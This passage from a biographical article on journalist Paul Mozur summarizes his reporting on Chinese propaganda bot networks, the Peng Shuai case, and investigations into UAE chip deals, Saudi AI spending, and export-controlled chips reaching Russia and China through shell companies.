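Some of the accounts in such campaigns once belonged to real people. In ProPublica's *How China Built a Twitter Propaganda Machine Then Let It Loose on Coronavirus*, published in 2020, Kao and Mia Shuang Li described tracking more than 10,000 suspected fake Twitter accounts. The owner's college and photograph disappeared from one profile, and the account was soon posting Chinese propaganda under another name. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Astroturfing*, which studied a network of more than 2,000 accounts, found that some had plausible names, photographs and friends, and that a few of these were hijacked, while much cruder accounts, probably automated, amplified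 the network's messages.

In *Selling China's Story*, Baughman describes Chinese agencies at all levels hiring companies to post favorable stories on Western platforms, much as local governments had bought Urun's software for use in China. It is usually much harder to link a particular group of fake accounts to a contract.

#### Peng Shuai

The best-known case from 2021 is that of the tennis star Peng Shuai, who used Weibo to accuse Zhang Gaoli, a former vice premier, of sexual assault. According to ProPublica's *China Unleashed Its Propaganda Machine on Peng Shuai’s #MeToo Accusation*, censors mobilized within 20 minutes. They banned several hundred keywords and for a while restricted discussion of tennis itself. They left Peng's account in place but removed it from search results. When a Times employee later tested the controls by commenting on a French Embassy post about protecting women,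 the comment did not display.

Abroad, where the authorities could not delete the story, state media tried to show that Peng was well. China's international broadcaster posted an image of an email, supposedly from her, that withdrew the accusation. A cursor visible in the image made people wonder who had written the email. Hu Xijin, the editor of Global Times, then posted videos of her at a restaurant.

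Reporters analyzing Twitter found 97 fake accounts promoting these messages. Nearly all followed nobody and had no followers, a sign that someone had created them only to boost other people's posts. They belonged to a group of more than 1,700 suspicious accounts, over half of them less than three months old. These accounts posted mostly on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. Beijing time, with a dip at lunch. That schedule suggests office workers in China but does not prove it, since Taipei, Singapore and Perth share Beijing's time zone. Many of the accounts had earlier attacked critics of the Chinese government. Together, these signs make a coordinated campaign very likely, though the analysis did not identify who ran or paid for the accounts.

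Twitter removed all 97 accounts for violating its rules on manipulation and spam. Hu wrote that he "never knew" bot-like accounts were interacting with his posts. China's Foreign Ministry declined to comment, and the internet regulator did not respond. The International Olympic Committee, whose president had held a video call with Peng, defended its efforts but did not explain why it had not publicly mentioned her accusation.

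Accounts without followers probably persuaded few people directly, although they can make a post look popular or crowd out critics. The campaign as a whole seems to have failed abroad. The staged scenes drew more suspicion, and the Women's Tennis Association suspended its tournaments in China on December 1. The effect inside China is harder to judge because censors removed the conversations that might have shown what people thought.

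ProPublica's *How Bots and Fake Accounts Push China’s Vision of Winter Olympic Wonderland* (2022), a follow-up and another collaboration with the Times, found more than 3,000 inauthentic-looking Twitter accounts promoting that year's Winter Olympics. It also came closer to measuring reach. One cartoon from an account called Spicy Panda received 281 reposts, all from fake-looking accounts, and little other engagement. Twitter suspended hundreds of the accounts. Hua Chunying, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, had earlier defended China's use of Western platforms as an "extra channel" against negative portrayals.

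Besides fake accounts, China's effort included a $300,000 contract between its New York consulate and an American company that recruited social media stars to promote the Games. The stars' audiences were presumably real. Schoenmakers (2021), in *Tracking China’s Social Media Influence Operations*, notes that official Chinese accounts have millions of followers but that their real impact is unclear. Researchers can use repost counts to show that a message failed to spread, but not to determine whether the people who saw it believed it.

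The propaganda reporting won a second Loeb Award, in the international category (Roush, 2022, *NY Times, WSJ both take home three Loeb Awards*). UCLA Anderson School of Management's *Lifetime Achievement Award presented to Michelle Singletary of The Washington Post* (2022) lists the entry as "China Propaganda" and names Mozur, Zhong, Kao, Krolik, Aliza Aufrichtig, Muyi Xiao, Nailah Morgan and Gray Beltran. ProPublica identified the investigation of the Uighur videos as the winner, so it is unclear whether the judges also considered the Peng Shuai story. The same eight journalists received a 2022 innovation award from the Society of Publishers in Asia for "How China Spreads Propaganda" (SOPA, 2022).

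## Reporting on A.I. chips and the countries competing for them

Mozur covered A.I. as a national ambition before he covered the trade in the hardware behind it. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in A.I. by 2030, and he reported on its plans for the Times. His February 2024 story described China in a weaker position, with its technology companies caught off guard by breakthroughs in generative A.I. and dependent on software that American companies had released openly. That story appears on his author page at The Japan Times, which republishes Times articles. The page also lists earlier stories about chips, including two from 2022, one on Taiwan's role as the biggest producer of the most advanced chips and one on American plans to limit sales to Chinese firms.

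Those American limits are export controls, government rules that restrict which countries and companies may buy a technology. Officials feared that China would use A.I. chips to develop weapons, watch dissidents and overtake the United States in A.I. In his recent investigations, all with colleagues, Mozur has mostly reported on how buyers get chips despite the controls, either by negotiating better access or using middlemen.

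### Two deals with the United Arab Emirates

Eric Lipton, David Yaffe-Bellany, Bradley Hope, Tripp Mickle and Mozur published the most prominent of these investigations on September 15, 2025. They interviewed more than 75 people and reviewed private correspondence about two deals that the Emirates made within two weeks of each other. The Pulitzer Prizes reprint the article in full.

The first deal benefited World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Donald Trump, his friend Steve Witkoff and their sons had announced two months before the 2024 election. In March 2025 the company said it would issue a stablecoin called USD1, a digital coin with a fixed price of one dollar. The company invests the dollars customers pay for the coins and keeps the return. In May, Witkoff's son Zach announced that MGX, an Emirati investment firm, would use USD1 to invest $2 billion in Binance, a large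 crypto exchange. Binance would get the coins, and World Liberty would hold the dollars behind them. At a return of 4 percent, those dollars would earn the company about $80 million a year as long as nobody cashed in the coins. A Trump family business owned 60 percent of World Liberty that spring.

Two weeks after the announcement, the White House agreed to let the Emirates buy hundreds of thousands of the most advanced A.I. chips. A proposal in early May had raised the number from about 100,000 a year to 500,000, with a fifth going to G42, an Emirati technology company. According to the Trump administration, the Emirates would in return spend hundreds of billions of dollars on American industry over a decade. Trump announced the agreement in Abu Dhabi and did not publicly mention the $2 billion transaction.

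Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser, was on the other side of both deals, since he controls G42 and chairs MGX. According to the article, Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, argued for giving the Emirates the chips while his family's company was securing the crypto investment. The clearest link was Fiacc Larkin, who ran G42's crypto work and joined World Liberty as "chief strategic adviser" in January 2025, so he worked for both companies while G42 stood to gain from the chip talks. The reporters based this on his LinkedIn profile and three people familiar with the matter. Larkin did not respond to the reporters, and G42's spokesman did not address their questions about him.

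David Sacks, the White House adviser on A.I. and crypto, was a key figure in the chip negotiations but was less closely connected to the crypto deal. He still worked at Craft Ventures, an investment firm that had backed BitGo, the company storing the reserves behind USD1. Craft's early investors included an Emirati state fund that Sheikh Tahnoon now oversees. The White House counsel had given Sacks an ethics waiver on March 31, reasoning that A.I. investments made up less than 2 percent of his personal holdings.

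#### Why officials feared the chips would reach China

The Emirates had held joint exercises with the Chinese military, and G42 had worked widely with Chinese technology companies. American officials worried that China would get access to Emirati data centers and use them to build better weapons. The chips would not have to leave the Emirates, because customers can use a data center's computing power remotely.

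Sheikh Tahnoon had already asked the Biden administration for chips. Alan Estevez, then an under secretary of commerce, recalled warning him to choose either the Americans or the Chinese as his technology partner. The sheikh got a deal between G42 and Microsoft for a small number of chips, with limits on their use. G42 also agreed to remove certain Chinese technology from its operations.

Some of Trump's officials wanted tighter rules. David Feith, the senior director for technology on the National Security Council, pushed a plan to restrict foreign access to the best chips for at least a year. In early April, Trump fired him and five other council officials after meeting with the activist Laura Loomer for about 30 minutes. According to the article, the firing "turned the tide" for the Emirates. Loomer said she opposed Feith partly because of his father's politics, and that chips had nothing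 to do with it.

The remaining skeptics wanted the Emirates to promise in advance to cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks argued that further demands could prevent the deal and that negotiators could settle the security guarantees later. Some skeptics thought his open support had already reduced their leverage. They still had some, since the agreement needed final approval and the chips would arrive over several years.

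#### What the reporters found and did not find

The article states that there was no evidence that anyone explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. The reporters found the same people on both sides, deals two weeks apart, and Trump administration staff members who were worried about conflicts of interest.

Each deal also has an innocent explanation. Sacks argued that the United States would lead in A.I. if data centers everywhere ran on American-designed chips, and many technology executives agreed. MGX said it had compared several stablecoins and chosen USD1 for reasons including "business suitability" and compliance history. The Emirates also asked for approval of a factory run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, but the final agreement left it out. People with knowledge of the talks said Witkoff first advised against pushing for the factory and later, with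 Sacks, supported it.

An official can break ethics rules without trading favors. One rule is meant to keep officials out of matters that could benefit them or their relatives, so the important dispute is over how much Witkoff took part in the chip talks. Four administration officials described him as a valuable supporter of the Emirates because Trump listened to him. In text messages that the reporters reviewed, a G42 executive praised Witkoff and said a company official was seeking his help. The White House said Witkoff was "briefed" on the talks but "did not participate", and denied that he had attended the meetings about the factory. It called the crypto transaction "totally unrelated to any government business", and World Liberty also denied any connection.

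World Liberty said in May that Witkoff was fully divesting from the company, but a disclosure document showed that in August he still had a financial interest in it. The White House said he was still divesting. It also said Sacks had no financial interest in the chip deal, and G42 said it was committed to safeguards and audits.

The harshest judgments in the article come from people outside the administration. Brad Carson, a former Army official who runs a nonprofit that advises the government on A.I., said a president should make security decisions in the American interest, not "the commercial interests of the people involved". Carson's criticism does not necessarily reflect the views of Mozur, whose own public comments on A.I. have been about surveillance.

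The chip agreement was still awaiting final approval when the article appeared. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of its yearly share in the May proposal. A month earlier Trump had pardoned Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, who had pleaded guilty to money-laundering violations.

#### The 2026 Pulitzer Prize

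The article was part of the Times staff entry that won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting. It was the second winning entry to include Mozur's work, after the one for public service in 2021. The citation praises stories showing how Trump had "shattered constraints on conflicts of interest" and does not mention chips or China. Three other articles in the entry, none with Mozur's byline, covered World Liberty's earlier deals, Trump's demand that the Justice Department pay him about $230 million, and his political donors.

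The credit line lists each reporter's location but not what each one contributed. Lipton was in Washington, Yaffe-Bellany in New York and Dubai, Hope in London, Mickle in San Francisco and Mozur in Taipei. Mozur's location may mean that he worked on the dispute over the TSMC factory, but this is a guess. Adam Satariano, who had already written about the Gulf with Mozur, was one of six contributing reporters.

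### Saudi Arabia's A.I. plans

A year earlier, Satariano and Mozur had reported on Saudi Arabia, the Emirates' larger neighbor. *'To the future'* (2024) described executives from Amazon, Google and TikTok who had come for Saudi money and sat through a three-hour traffic jam to reach a technology conference in the desert outside Riyadh. The kingdom had long financed other countries' technology companies and was now spending on computing power and research to build its own industry.

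The Saudi government was happy to advertise this policy, so there was less to uncover than in the Emirati case. The story was valuable because it showed early on why both Washington and Beijing cared about the Gulf. The Star's *Saudis on AI spending blitz* (2024), an edition of the same story, says the White House brokered Microsoft's investment in G42 partly to reduce China's influence. For China, the region offered a big market, rich investors and a way to gain influence in countries traditionally allied with the United States.

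The reporters also interviewed Jürgen Schmidhuber, an A.I. pioneer who heads a program at the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. Schmidhuber hoped to revive the region's golden age of science and said, "Yes, it will cost money, but there's a lot of money in this country." His optimism is unsurprising, since he works for a Saudi university. The country also needed American permission to buy the most advanced chips. When the Commerce Department cleared G42's purchase in November 2025, it gave Humain, a Saudi state-backed A.I. company, the same allowance.

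### Restricted chips reaching Russia through Hong Kong

Krolik and Mozur (2024) reported in *How US Chips Continue to End Up in Russian Missiles* that Russia had obtained nearly $4 billion in restricted chips since the war in Ukraine began. The story covered chips and sensors for weapons rather than A.I. chips, but it showed how easily a buyer could get around export controls.

Many of the goods passed through shell companies in Hong Kong, which exist mainly on paper and can hide the real buyer. At least four of them, including Olax Finance and Rikkon Holding, shared an office at 135 Bonham Strand, near the financial district. In the story's opening, carried by The Japan Times (2024), a visitor finds the number 704 fading on the office door, an air-conditioning advertisement stuck in the crack and nobody answering. Companies at this address had acquired millions of restricted chips and sensors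 for Russian military technology companies, many of them under American sanctions.

The reporting relied mainly on trade data. According to Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia*, the Times examined nearly 800,000 shipments from 2022 to 2024, involving more than 6,000 companies. The shipments averaged about $5,000 each. The trade is hard to stop partly because inspectors would have to find many small consignments, and because the owners of a sanctioned shell company can register another.

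The trade has continued. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) cites court records about an Italian drilling head that a procurement network sent to a Russian buyer through a Hong Kong intermediary in 2024. It appeared in the paperwork as "working tools". David O'Sullivan, the European Union's sanctions envoy, acknowledged that evasion persists but said the sanctions had still badly damaged Russia's economy and military. He is defending his own policy, but he could still be right, because even when smuggling continues, sanctions can make goods slower and more expensive to get.

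### Megaspeed and the chips in Malaysia

In October 2025, less than a month after the Emirati article, Mozur, Ana Swanson and Tripp Mickle used similar methods to report on A.I. chips. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) is about Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud computing company 7Road split off its overseas operation. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments. Megaspeed's chip purchases would have been illegal if it had remained a Chinese subsidiary.

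*How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (Roush, 2026) reprints part of an interview in which Mickle and Swanson recalled how the reporting began. In August 2025 they heard talk in the industry about a company they did not know. They then found a LinkedIn photograph of Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, beside Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, at a party in Taipei. The two are not related. For Swanson, the "clincher" was trade records showing enormous shipments from California to Malaysia.

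Those records listed more than 200 shipments, worth nearly $2 billion, to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, between June 2024 and June 2025. Most came from Aivres, a California company that the research platform WireScreen identified as a subsidiary of Inspur. The United States had sanctioned Inspur, a big Chinese technology company, in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. Nvidia cannot sell to Inspur without a special license, but legal experts told the Times that Aivres could buy freely because it was based in the United States. This may be the article's most useful finding, because that gap in the rules exists whether or not Megaspeed smuggled anything.

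The reporters visited sites in four countries and interviewed more than 30 people. Speedmatrix's registered address was a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. Its Johor office was in a shopping mall, where an administrator said of Speedmatrix's business, "It's not clear." In Singapore, a human resources manager said that most of Megaspeed's clients were Chinese and that most of its directors lived in China.

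#### Did the chips go to China?

Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which is a legal gray area. Moving the chips to China would clearly have been illegal, but the evidence for that was much weaker. When an American official inspected the Malaysian data center in September 2024, some of the Nvidia equipment was still in boxes. This looked suspicious because some companies show inspectors their chips and then ship them elsewhere, but it could also have meant that a new data center was behind schedule. American officials suspected diversion but had no conclusive evidence.

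Nvidia said its employees had visited Megaspeed's sites several times, most recently in the week of publication, and had found no sign of diversion. It also said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia had a commercial interest in believing its customer. Corporate documents showed that Megaspeed belonged to a shell company owned by James Tan, its listed Singaporean director. But the human resources manager said Tan was never in the office, and employees at the accounting firm where the shell company had its address did not know how to reach him. Megaspeed said it complied with relevant laws. The Commerce Department would not confirm an investigation, but Singapore's police said they were conducting one. Aaron Bartnick, who had worked on technology security in the Biden administration, thought the "many red flags" should have made Nvidia reconsider.

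Later research confirmed some smuggling, though on a far smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit whose analysis the Times had used in 2025, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1 percent of what Megaspeed had bought. Experts quoted in the Times article thought smugglers had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips into China. Because smugglers hide their trade, the documented shipments are probably a small but unknown share of it.

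The photograph from Taipei mattered more than the boxes. About a year later, the Times reported that Alice Huang had targeted Jensen Huang in an alleged Chinese spy plot, according to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned over the Times's reporting but was back in the job by late November 2026 (Young, *What are AI chips, and what's so special about Nvidia?*, 2026). A follow-up by three other Times reporters, Jonathan Swan, Julian Barnes and Maggie Haberman, described more than a year of contacts between Alice Huang and China's Ministry of State Security. The follow-up, republished in The Straits Times as *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), still describes the smuggling of Nvidia chips only as a possibility. China called the espionage allegations "pure fabrication", according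 to The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026).
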